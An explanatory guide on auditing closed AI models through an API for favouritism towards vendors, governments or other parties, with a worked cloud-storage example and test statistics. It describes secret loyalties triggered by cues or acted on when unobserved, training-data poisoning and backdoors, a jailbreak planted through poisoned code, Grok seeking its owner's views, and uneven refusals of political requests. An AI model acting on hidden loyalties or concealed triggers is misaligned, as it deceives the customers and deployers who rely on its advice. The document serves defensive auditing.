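# How Deployers Can Check Whether a Closed AI Model Favours Its Vendor or Another Party

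## What a deployer can and cannot see of a vendor's model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on very broad data that can serve as the base for many products. Training one is expensive, and most organisations that use such models rent them. The vendor is the company that trains the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product or service on a vendor's model and is responsible for it to its own customers, such as a bank with a support chatbot. The deployer's software uses an API (application programming interface) to send requests to the vendor's servers and receive replies. Some vendors also publish models that anyone can download and examine, but a deployer never holds a copy of a closed model.

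Suppose a small firm sells an online adviser that recommends cloud services, and runs it on a model from a vendor that also sells cloud services. A customer needs somewhere to store ten years of invoices, and the adviser recommends a product and gives reasons. If the adviser favours its vendor's storage, the vendor gains a sale and the firm has given its customer bad advice, possibly without knowing it. Many firms could be in this position. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 20 common software tasks for which several large companies offer comparable services. For file storage, it lists products from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and IBM, each of which makes its own models or, in Microsoft's case, has close ties to a company that does.

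### One request, layer by layer

The customer's question about invoices passes through several layers before an answer comes back, and each of them can change the answer.

Vendor software can decide which model handles a request. OpenAI has used an automatic router to do this in its ChatGPT app, but it wrote in the system card for GPT-5 (the technical and safety document that accompanied the model) that the API gives developers direct access to the model they name. What runs under that name can still change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record changes to GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and to GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, both in ChatGPT and in the API, with the names unchanged. OpenAI described the February change as one of style and quality that would more reliably put the most important information first, and the order of information matters quite a lot in a product that makes recommendations.

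Routing can also depend on what the customer asks. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, after criticism, would make a hidden safeguard in its Claude Fable 5 model visible to customers. The safeguard flagged requests about developing frontier AI models. Under the change, flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model, Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Anthropic continued to downgrade some requests, partly because its terms of service restrict competing uses. The safeguard touched on Anthropic's own commercial position, and customers could not observe it until Anthropic decided to make it visible.

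The vendor can also add its own instructions to the text the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then "system" messages, which only OpenAI can supply, then the developer's instructions (the developer here is the deployer), then the end user's. In the October 2025 version, since revised, OpenAI says it may insert system messages into API requests and that developers "may not be aware of the existence or contents" of them. The cloud-adviser firm might therefore write "compare all suppliers on price and reliability" and have no way to read a higher-ranking instruction from the vendor.

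Developers have observed the effects of this layer. The programmer Simon Willison sent GPT-5 a two-word request for the current date and got the right answer, which a model cannot know from training. When he added an instruction to speak French, the reply changed language but still gave the date. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) took this as confirmation that OpenAI was giving the model a date in text that the developer's own prompt did not replace. A forum thread from February 2026, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, shows how this can interfere with testing. A developer who needed repeatable tests told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February. Three used that date, but OpenAI's gpt-5-mini answered 12 February, adding that a system message gave that date and took priority over the developer's instructions. Another participant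 posted what they presented as the rest of the hidden text for a different OpenAI model. The posted text set defaults for formatting, length and tone, which developers could override.

None of that concerns products or suppliers, and a date is among the most harmless things a vendor could insert. But the episodes show that vendors can insert text, that this text can override the deployer's own wording, and that deployers learn what was inserted mostly by inference.

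The text then reaches the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that turn an input into an output. The weights can favour one supplier even if no written instruction tells the model to do so. The deployer sees neither the weights nor the training data that shaped them. Some models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but the deployer may not see this either. OpenAI withholds it from developers, except possibly in summary. Its reasons are that the chain of thought may contain content that breaks the company's behaviour rules, and that competitors could exploit it.

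Many products also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, and tools, which are programs the model can call. If the cloud-adviser firm keeps its own price list and its own search software, it can see all of this layer, but vendors increasingly offer to run it instead. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI added healthcare configurations to its API in November 2026, some of which can search a dedicated medical evidence index and return cited findings. A deployer can check those citations, but would find it harder to learn what the index leaves out or why one source ranks above another. With the Agents API, which OpenAI opened for public testing in September 2026, the vendor also manages long sessions and "context compaction", which shortens earlier material so that the session still fits into the model's input.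 If compaction dropped one supplier's price quote from a long consultation, the final recommendation could change and the firm might never learn why.

Finally, filters can block a request or a reply, and vendors sometimes report a good deal about them. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its developer documentation, explains that several Claude models include safety classifiers, separate software that can decline a request. The deployer then receives a normal response with a marker that identifies it as a refusal and a field that names the policy area. The deployer thus knows that a filter acted and roughly why, but not how the classifier reached its decision. It can send the same request to another Claude model, but it needs to record which model answered, or its logs will mix the advice of two models under one label.

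### Conflict of interest and favouritism

A conflict of interest exists when someone who can shape the model's output gains if that output departs from what serves the deployer or its customers. The cloud adviser's vendor has one because it sells storage and controls most of the layers above, even if the model never gives a biased answer. The firm could also have a conflict towards its customers, for instance if a cloud company paid it for referrals. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, treats vendors and deployers alike in this respect and points out that neither currently has to disclose such conflicts in AI agents (systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision). It also notes that the customer may never see the options an agent passed over. In one of its examples, an AI travel agent books a more expensive, affiliated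 hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

Favouritism is a measurable tilt of outputs towards one party, beyond what the merits of the options explain, whether or not anyone intended it. It is hard to tell how much the merits explain. If the adviser's model recommends its vendor's storage in 50 of 100 trials, that might be favouritism, or the storage might suit half the customers. Catal and colleagues therefore use control models from companies with no known tie to the party under study. If the controls recommend the same storage in 35 of the 100 trials, the estimated tilt is 15 percentage points. In one of their illustrations, a messaging task, all the models shown wrote code for Google's service except Amazon's Nova Pro, which wrote code for Amazon's. A Google model's choice of Google there is not in itself a sign of favouritism, because most of its competitors' models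 made the same choice.

Even a clear tilt does not show what caused it. The vendor might have trained the model to promote its services. But the training data might also contain a lot of the vendor's documentation, which is plausible since a company would naturally use its own manuals, or a product's popularity might carry different weight in different training sets. Catal and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of intent, and that control models reduce such confounds but do not eliminate them. A model may also tilt towards a company that has never had any dealings with its vendor, while a vendor with a strong conflict of interest may sell a model with no measurable tilt.

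A customer who overpays for storage loses the same amount whether the model's bias is accidental or deliberate. The cause matters when the firm decides what to do next, because a vendor may be glad to fix an accidental bias, while a deliberate one suggests there could be others.

### Three claims of rising difficulty

A deployer that wants to reassure its customers could mean any of these:

1. The model shows no favouritism on the tasks tested.
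2. The model shows no favouritism in ordinary use.
3. The model has no hidden loyalty.

A deployer can check whether a model favours a party on specific tasks. It can write a few hundred questions about storage, put them to the vendor's model and some control models, and compare how often each favours that party. The result has a margin of error and applies only to those questions, as worded, on the date of the test. It can support the claim that any tilt is no larger than a few percentage points, but not that there is none.

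Ordinary use covers more than any test set. Customers ask about things the firm did not think of, in long conversations, with documents attached. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after deployment, because the inputs shift, users adapt to what the system tells them and new uses turn up. They add that companies can engineer good results on a known test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. For API customers, the vendor may also update the model after the test. To support a claim about ordinary use, the firm therefore has to keep sampling real traffic.

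A secret loyalty is a model's undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular party, called its principal, which could be the vendor, a government or a single executive. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines the disposition as one that somebody caused intentionally, which distinguishes it from favouritism. The agenda also distinguishes loyalties by how broadly they activate. A narrow loyalty activates only under a specific condition, such as the presence of a password or a particular customer's name, and the model otherwise behaves normally. A model with a broad loyalty looks for a chance to help its principal in every conversation.

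Testing a random sample of requests can easily miss favouritism that appears only in rare cases. Suppose the cloud adviser's model steers customers to the vendor only when a request mentions a certain defence contractor, and one request in 100,000 does. A test of 2,000 requests drawn at random from real traffic has about a 2% chance of including even one such request. Over a million requests, the behaviour would affect around ten customers. The firm could truthfully report that favouritism in ordinary use was too small to measure, even though the customers someone had reason to target got corrupted advice. Conversely, a model with no loyalty to anyone can fail a simple test of storage questions because of its training data.

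### Four kinds of access

How well an investigator can check these claims depends largely on what they can access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) set out the terms that much of the later literature uses.

| Access | What it gives | What it could add for the cloud adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more | A count of how often the model recommends the vendor's storage |
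| Grey-box | Black-box access plus some internal information, such as token probabilities (how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text) or selected activations (intermediate values in its computation) | A measure of how narrowly a competitor's product lost |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and architecture | A search inside the model for signs that the vendor's name has a special influence on its choices |
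| Outside-the-box | Training data, documentation, logs, source code and staff | A look at the vendor's inserted instructions, or at how much of its marketing went into training |

Outside-the-box access concerns everything around the model and can accompany any of the other kinds of access, so the kinds do not form a single scale. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access to the model from information about it, and both from the time an evaluator gets. Time is the only one of these that deployers have plenty of. Outside evaluators may have only days with a model before its release, whereas the cloud-adviser firm can keep testing for as long as it remains a customer.

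A deployer usually has black-box access to the model, in a few cases with token probabilities as well. Whether black-box access can ever be enough for a serious audit is disputed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum because it yields concrete evidence about the actual system. A deployer can also see its own side of the exchange, which an outsider cannot. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) discuss a case close to the cloud adviser: a financial advice firm whose assistant, running on another company's model, starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can compare its logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool-call records, and can replay the parts it controls. That may well be enough to find a planted document in its own retrieval store. The firm cannot tell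 whether someone poisoned the model's training data, but the vendor can investigate that. A regulator who later has only the outputs can conclude less than either the firm or the vendor. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the firm's position "grey-box", but the table uses that term differently, since none of the firm's extra evidence comes from inside the model.

That evidence depends on what the firm records. If the firm logs only the customer's question and the final answer, it cannot tell whether a bias came from the model or from a lopsided price list in its own database. If it also logs the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the model version the API reported, the time and any refusal marker, it can rule out its own components first. The log will still not include any instructions the vendor inserted.

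## How a vendor's or a third party's interest can enter a model's answers

The interest of a vendor or another party can enter at any layer between a customer's question and the reply. The table lists eight routes. The last column matters to deployers because a fault that journalists find in a vendor's own chat product, such as ChatGPT, may be absent from the API. These products run on much the same models as the API, but with extra instructions and tools.

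| Route | Who can gain | Does anyone have to intend it? | Constant or conditional | Does it reach API customers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven training data | Whoever has the most text, or the most flattering text, in the data | No | Mostly constant, but can vary with language | Yes |
| Choices in later training | The vendor, or anyone its rules happen to protect | No | Either | Yes |
| Instructions added at serving | Usually the vendor | Someone writes the instruction, but may not foresee its effect | Either | Only if the vendor adds them to API requests |
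| Default search sources and tools | Owners of the sources | No | Conditional on the model searching | Only if the deployer uses the vendor's tools |
| Text that outsiders write to sway models | The outsider | Yes | Conditional on the model reading it | Yes, even through the deployer's own documents |
| Poisoned training data | The attacker | Yes | Often conditional | Yes |
| Pressure from a state | The government | The state intends it; the vendor may only comply | Often conditional on topic or language | Depends on whether it shaped the model or only the chat product |
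| An insider at the vendor | The insider, or whoever recruited them | Yes | Either | Yes, if the insider can change the model or the servers behind the API |

### Training data and later training

A model first learns from a very large body of text, in which some parties appear far more often than others. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products. One product had a real brand name and nine had invented ones, but all ten had the same rating, price, number of reviews and description. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, which Chu and Hou attribute to name recognition. But with a rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star, an invented brand won about half of its contests with the real one. If cloud storage works the same way, familiarity would matter most to the adviser's customers when several suppliers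 are about equally good, which is also when no recommendation would be obviously wrong.

Governments can also gain from uneven training data, and the evidence about the cause is better in their case. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text from media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64%, and the share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. To test whether such text changes a model, they further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on 6,400 examples. On political questions in Chinese, the retrained model's answer was more favourable to the government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports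 that after 64,000 examples the retrained model described China as democratic, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

Nobody outside the vendors can run that experiment on a closed model. Waight and colleagues instead asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, and nine human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment, since Chinese and English text differ in many ways besides state media. Solomon Messing, one of the paper's authors, later repeated the comparison on newer models and found that all of them still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese. This tilt can arise even if the vendor has had no dealings with Beijing, and a deployer who tests in English but serves customers in Chinese could miss it.

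Comparing the model with control models probably wouldn't reveal it either, because a tilt that every vendor's model learned from similar web text largely cancels out. The cloud-adviser firm wants this cancellation when it investigates its own vendor. To investigate a third party that every model might favour, the firm needs another baseline, such as the same question in another language.

After this first stage, vendors train the model further on examples and ratings of the answers they want. A vendor could use this stage to promote its own products, but it could also unintentionally train the model to favour another party. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) offers a possible example. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models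 refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of requests about freer ones. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where no such restrictions apply.

According to Osmonbekov, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. In a separate test that asked for opinions, models that advised against protesting in a restrictive country often cited the legal and physical risk to the user. A model trained to keep users out of trouble might well give that advice, which would still benefit the governments that make protest dangerous.

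That explanation is a guess, and the Board could not determine the cause. It lists biased training data, interactions between training methods and deliberate restrictions as possible causes. Asking the models did not help, because some cited a general policy against criticising named leaders but then wrote the same kind of flyer about other named leaders. The Board tested the models through the commercial interfaces of Google and Microsoft, so deployers are exposed to the same behaviour. It warns that products built on the models could pass on the restrictions without anyone noticing.

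### Instructions and search: the Grok case

Instructions added when the model is served are the quickest route, because a vendor can change them without retraining the model. They can also apply only under certain conditions. For example, an instruction to mention the vendor's storage only to customers with more than 1,000 employees would be easy to write and hard to find from outside.

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within days users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. An instruction to do so seemed the obvious explanation. Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he reproduced the behaviour in xAI's paid chat product by asking whom the model supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and demanding a one-word answer. The model searched X, the social network that had merged into xAI, for Musk's posts on the subject, and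 then answered "Israel". Its visible reasoning gave as grounds for the search that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), the data scientist Jeremy Howard found that 54 of 64 citations in one answer about the conflict referred to Musk's views.

The behaviour was inconsistent. Another user reported that Grok had searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, Grok ran several searches and gave a long comparison of arguments.

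Willison also obtained the system prompt, the standing instructions that xAI gave the model, and found that it didn't mention Musk and told Grok to look for sources representing all parties. His best guess was that the model "knew" xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so turned to Musk when someone asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this. xAI gave a similar account a few days later, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and "not from any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". It also said that it was working on a fix to the underlying model, as reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

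Outsiders cannot confirm xAI's account of the cause. The company's first remedy was a sentence in its own instructions to the model. A company using the same model through the API, with its own prompt and a search tool, could not count on that sentence and might have had to wait for xAI to fix the model itself. The evidence came from reasoning that users could read. A deployer whose vendor withholds the reasoning, as OpenAI does, would have seen only the word "Israel", with no clue to where it came from.

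Grok searched a network that belongs to the same company, which shows how a default source can introduce an interest into a model's answers. The vendor may have picked the source simply because it already had it. In a chat product, the vendor usually decides which sources are available and when the model consults them. A deployer using the API can avoid this particular problem by supplying its own search tool instead of using the vendor's.

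### Text written to sway a model

Documents can influence a model's answers even when the deployer uses its own search tool. Sellers now write product descriptions to win recommendations from AI models, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In a second experiment, Chu and Hou kept the ten skincare products identical but added marketing copy to one invented brand. That brand beat the well-known brand in 73% of trials when its copy included made-up clinical evidence, about 12% when it made an urgent sales pitch about limited stock, and roughly 4% when it was neutral. The models could not check the clinical claims, so the result shows how they treat unverified text in their input, not how they would behave with time to investigate.

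A supplier's brochure in the firm's own database could have this effect on the cloud adviser without the vendor's involvement. The advantage may not last, because when all nine invented brands used such copy, the models went back to the well-known brand in 93.8% of trials. Sellers have a reason to try this even where they can buy advertisements. OpenAI began testing labelled advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026 and says they do not influence its answers, but a seller may value a place in the answer more than an advertisement below it.

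### Pressure from a state

State pressure is a government's deliberate attempt to shape what a model says, unlike the accidental influence of state media. The vendor need not share the government's aims. Beijing regulates what AI systems generate so that their statements about China match the Communist Party's positions, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

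In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. That ratio makes the underlying rates sound higher than they were, at least for one model. In one of CAISI's datasets, DeepSeek V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI also has a stake in the subject. Its announcement presented the results as proof of American dominance in AI, and its test for Chinese government narratives cannot show whether a model favours the US government's views.

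CAISI's next evaluation shows how much the language of the questions can matter. It tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a larger set of questions and found that the model agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A deployer who tested the model carefully, but only in English, could reasonably conclude that there was little to worry about.

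CEIAS found that some topics could prompt official Chinese positions even when the question was about another country. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Party messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which covers more than 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots, found almost no difference between Mandarin, English, French and Japanese. This seems to conflict with CAISI's result for Kimi, but they could both be right because the questions and scoring differed, and a chatbot may have filters and instructions that the underlying model lacks.

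That last possibility matters to a deployer choosing between an API and a downloadable copy. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese models it tested and ran them on its own servers, and it warned that the vendors' APIs might give different results. The assessment describes no benchmark for political narratives, so it does not show whether GLM-5.2 has the tilt that CAISI measured in earlier Chinese models. The tilt also does not always carry over to models that other companies derive from a Chinese one. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, and a model derived from it that said such evidence existed.

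### Poisoned data and insiders

Poisoning means placing material in the training data so that the model learns something its vendor did not choose. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get past its safety limits. The paper also cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 documents to plant a hidden behaviour in models of various sizes, up to 13 billion parameters. Such a behaviour can stay dormant until a trigger activates it. Because it is in the model's weights, API customers and chat users are both exposed to it.

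An outsider who poisons public data cannot be sure that the vendor will collect it, that it will survive filtering or that it will work as intended. Data for later training is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They do not count financially motivated groups among the main threats, because the work is difficult and the returns are small. That seems right for the cloud adviser, because a storage company that wanted more recommendations could instead pay for persuasive product pages, which is cheaper, usually legal and, on Chu and Hou's evidence, likely to work.

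Insiders do not face the outsider's uncertainty. An engineer may be able to see how the filters work, and an executive may be able to override the security controls or pass off unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne base their concern about executives on cases from other industries, including Volkswagen's emissions fraud and Enron. These cases show that senior staff sometimes deceive customers, but not how often anyone tampers with a model. An insider might not need to touch the training data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) points out that someone could replace a deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt, and says that leading AI companies probably do not reliably prevent this.

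### Secret loyalty

An attacker who wanted lasting influence might try to give a model a secret loyalty. A secret loyalty must be both hidden and intended, which rules out most of the cases so far. Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, for example, looked like loyalty to a principal, but according to xAI nobody had planned them. If a vendor published a rule that its model should protect the vendor's reputation, the loyalty would be overt. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with overt loyalties, but that secret ones call for technical defences.

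Besides how broadly a loyalty activates, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* considers a second dimension, action breadth: what the model then does, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks would help its principal. For a cloud adviser whose model was secretly loyal to its vendor, the extremes on both dimensions might look like this:

| | One fixed action | The model chooses its actions |
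|---|---|---|
| **Fixed trigger** | If a request names a certain defence contractor, the model recommends the vendor's storage | If a request names that contractor, the model looks for any way to help the vendor, such as playing down a rival's security or suggesting a longer contract |
| **The model judges when to act** | The model recommends the vendor's storage whenever it thinks nobody will check | The model weighs each conversation for a chance to help the vendor and picks the means |

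A loyalty in the top left corner requires the model to do little more than link a cue to a response. In the bottom right corner, the model has to understand what its principal wants, recognise an opportunity and judge the risk of exposure. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time still lacked the awareness and independence to scheme for an attacker in this way, but might gain them in the near future. Researchers have already trained simpler loyalties into open models.

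*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. The attacker must succeed in training the loyalty they intended, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must have enough ability and access to advance the principal's aims. The last condition is hard to meet for a plot to seize power but trivial for a storage recommendation, because any model good enough to run the adviser is good enough to skew its advice.

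The same essay gives reasons for some optimism. Its author thinks a single attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading AI company, so a loyalty in one vendor's model would probably be absent from another's, and comparing the two might expose it. The list of plausible principals is also limited, with roughly 25 high-priority ones by the author's count, mainly senior officials and the leaders of AI companies, and perhaps 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included. The cloud-adviser firm would draw up a different list, starting with its vendor, the vendor's main investors and any cloud company that partners with the vendor.

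## Designing a test for favouritism through an API

To find out whether employers discriminate, social scientists send out CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. With only API accounts, a deployer can test a model in a similar way by changing who stands to gain from a recommendation, keeping everything else fixed, and counting how often the recommendation changes. Most of the effort goes into ruling out other causes for those changes.

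### Parties and tasks

The cloud-adviser firm should decide which parties it is testing for before it sees any answers, because that choice can change the result. Catal and colleagues counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because of the companies' partnership. In single requests, GPT-5.4 chose services from this combined group only 0.5 percentage points more often than the control models did. The difference was +3.6 points for OpenAI's services alone and −3.2 points for Microsoft's Azure cloud alone. The firm would do better to test separately for favouritism towards its vendor, the vendor's investors and the vendor's partners.

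Each task needs several suppliers who could reasonably do the job, as in "Store ten years of invoices." A task such as "Store files that our staff already edit in Google Docs" has an obvious answer, so it can't be used to test for bias. Catal and colleagues checked the options against official documentation and split each scenario into four related tasks, so that no single wording would decide the result.

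The firm can ask the model open questions, which it answers from memory, or closed questions, which describe the products and ask it to choose between them. Open questions are closer to what a customer types. Closed questions let the firm control the merits of each product, and they also resemble the input to an AI adviser that looks products up in a database.

Even the verb in a test prompt can change the model's answer. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models for brands in 42 categories, from soda to cloud providers. In 26 of the categories, the brand the models recommended most often differed from the one they gave when simply asked to name a brand. For running shoes, they named Nike but recommended Brooks. A test that asks the model to "name a cloud storage service" could therefore give a precise result without showing which service the model would recommend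 to a customer.

The test should also include the product's own system prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) had models pair the names of AI models with pleasant and unpleasant words. In OpenAI's chat product, GPT-4o favoured its own name in at least 90% of the pairings. Through the API it showed no preference. Adding one line that identified the model as ChatGPT restored the preference, and a line that identified it as Gemini reversed it. Word association is very different from recommending storage, but the experiment shows how a test that omits the firm's system prompt could miss a bias which that prompt triggers. Testing the vendor's chat product would not be a substitute. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), compared the websites behind shopping advice from the APIs and from the chat products,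 and found an average overlap of 12% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini.

### Swapping the names

In a swap test, the firm writes two product sheets, A and B, of roughly equal merit. In half the trials, sheet A carries the name of the vendor's storage product and sheet B carries a rival's. In the other half, the firm swaps the names. If the model chooses sheet A in 70% of trials when it has the vendor's name and 50% when it has the rival's, the vendor's name has raised A's selection rate by 20 percentage points. This holds even if A describes a slightly better product, because the description is the same under both names.

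Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran a careful version of this test with 24 shopping questions and four models, each of which ranked five product pages. They replaced every name on one page with a placeholder, including product names, technologies, codes and the web address, then filled in the placeholders for different brands. The page's average rank was 3.21 under its true brand and product name and 3.65 under invented ones.

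Some of their other comparisons matter more for the cloud adviser. When two real brands that did not own the page took turns signing it, the better-known one did not rank significantly higher. But even the less-known one ranked 0.19 positions higher than an invented brand. Whether the models recognised the name at all seems to have mattered more than how popular the brand was. A firm that tested its vendor against a made-up supplier would therefore find apparent favouritism in almost any model, so it should use real rivals of similar standing.

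Removing the names doesn't fully disguise a product. When Monaco and colleagues asked the models to guess the brand behind a page with its names removed, the models were right 38% of the time. Cloud services have their own terms for storage tiers and access rules, so the firm would need to rewrite those too.

Testing with equally good products is also artificial. Chu and Hou found that when ratings, prices and review counts differed, these details explained 82.4% of the variation in rankings and brand explained only 1.2%. An unknown brand had to be priced about 7% lower than a famous one to beat it half the time. The firm can run a similar test by pricing the vendor's storage 5%, 10% and 20% above the rival's and seeing when the model stops recommending it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) similarly expresses the effect of marketing phrases as a price premium. A premium is more meaningful to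 a customer than a difference in percentage points, but it also depends on how much weight a model gives to price in general.

### Order, wording and repeats

Models often favour an option because of its place in the list. When Catal and colleagues had models build software over many steps, the models chose their own vendor's service 67% of the time when it was listed first and 30% when it was listed last. In single requests, IBM's Granite tended to choose the first option and Amazon's Nova Pro the last, so the effect of a fixed order would not cancel out in a comparison between models. Each option should appear in each position equally often, and every model should get the same set of orders.

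The same prompt can also produce different answers on different occasions, but rewording it tends to change the answer more. The test budget is therefore better spent on varied wordings than on many runs of a few questions. *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between two sets of recommended brands, from 0 for no brand in common to 1 for identical sets. Two runs of one prompt scored between 0.50 and 0.61, while two wordings of the same request, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM" (software for managing customer records), scored 0.29. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found a similar pattern outside brand recommendations. In 11 of 12 settings, two wordings of a question produced one right and one wrong answer more often than two samples of one wording did.

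There is also no standard number of repeats. Żatuchin (2026) originally published fixed tiers in *The Dice Roll Method*, but withdrew them after discovering that the underlying figures came from synthetic data. The corrected advice is to run a pilot and compare how much answers vary between repeats with how much they vary between questions. In a set of 250 distinct questions, one or two runs of each were enough for a reliable measurement. A firm with a limited budget will usually learn more from asking several hundred differently worded questions once or twice each than from asking 20 questions 20 times.

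The firm can take two precautions at no extra cost. It can interleave its requests to the different models, so that an outage or unannounced change does not affect all of one model's requests. It should also leave the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at the value the product uses, because otherwise the firm would be measuring behaviour that customers never see.

### The estimator and its margin of error

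The comparison with control models comes down to a subtraction:

gap = (rate at which the vendor's model picks the vendor's option) − (rate at which the control models pick it)

Without the control models' rate for comparison, a good product would make an impartial model look biased. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers and tested whether judges favoured their own family. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others made Qwen look strongly biased (0.160) and Yi almost neutral (−0.004), mainly because Qwen's answers were better. Comparing different judges' support for the same family's answers instead gave both Qwen and Yi a score of 0.076. Control models allow the same kind of comparison here, because the storage product stays fixed while the model choosing it changes.

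Suppose the adviser's model picks the vendor's storage in 40% of its answers and the controls pick it in 30%, a gap of 10 points. With 100 independent answers from each side, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.3 × 0.7/100), or about 0.067. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 10 ± 13 points, which includes zero. Quadrupling the sample to 400 answers from each side halves the margin to about 6.6 points, so the interval no longer includes zero.

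| Answers from each side | Independent answers they are worth | 95% interval for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, asked once | 100 | −3 to +23 |
| 400 questions, asked once | 400 | +3 to +17 |
| 1,920 questions, asked once | 1,920 | +7 to +13 |
| 20 questions, asked 20 times each | About 38, if repeats correlate at 0.5 | −11 to +31 |

The last row needs some explanation. If a question mentions an office that already uses the vendor's email, the model may recommend the vendor's storage in 19 of 20 repeats. Those repeats give a precise measure of how the model answers that question, but little information about how it answers others. Survey researchers have a formula for this, and *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to panels of AI auditors. Under the formula, k answers that have a correlation of ρ with one another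 are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 20 repeats are worth 1.9 independent answers, and no number of repeats is worth more than two. The 400 answers the firm paid for would be worth about 38. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, but the problem occurs in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions made the standard error on one common benchmark three times as large.

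Miller's remedy is to make the question the unit of analysis. For each question, the firm calculates how often the vendor's model chose the vendor's storage and subtracts the controls' rate on the same question. It then averages these differences and calculates the standard error from how much they vary across questions. If the vendor's model and the controls tend to choose the vendor's storage more often on the same questions, this paired comparison gives a narrower interval than the formula above. If several questions are variants of one scenario, the scenario should be the unit.

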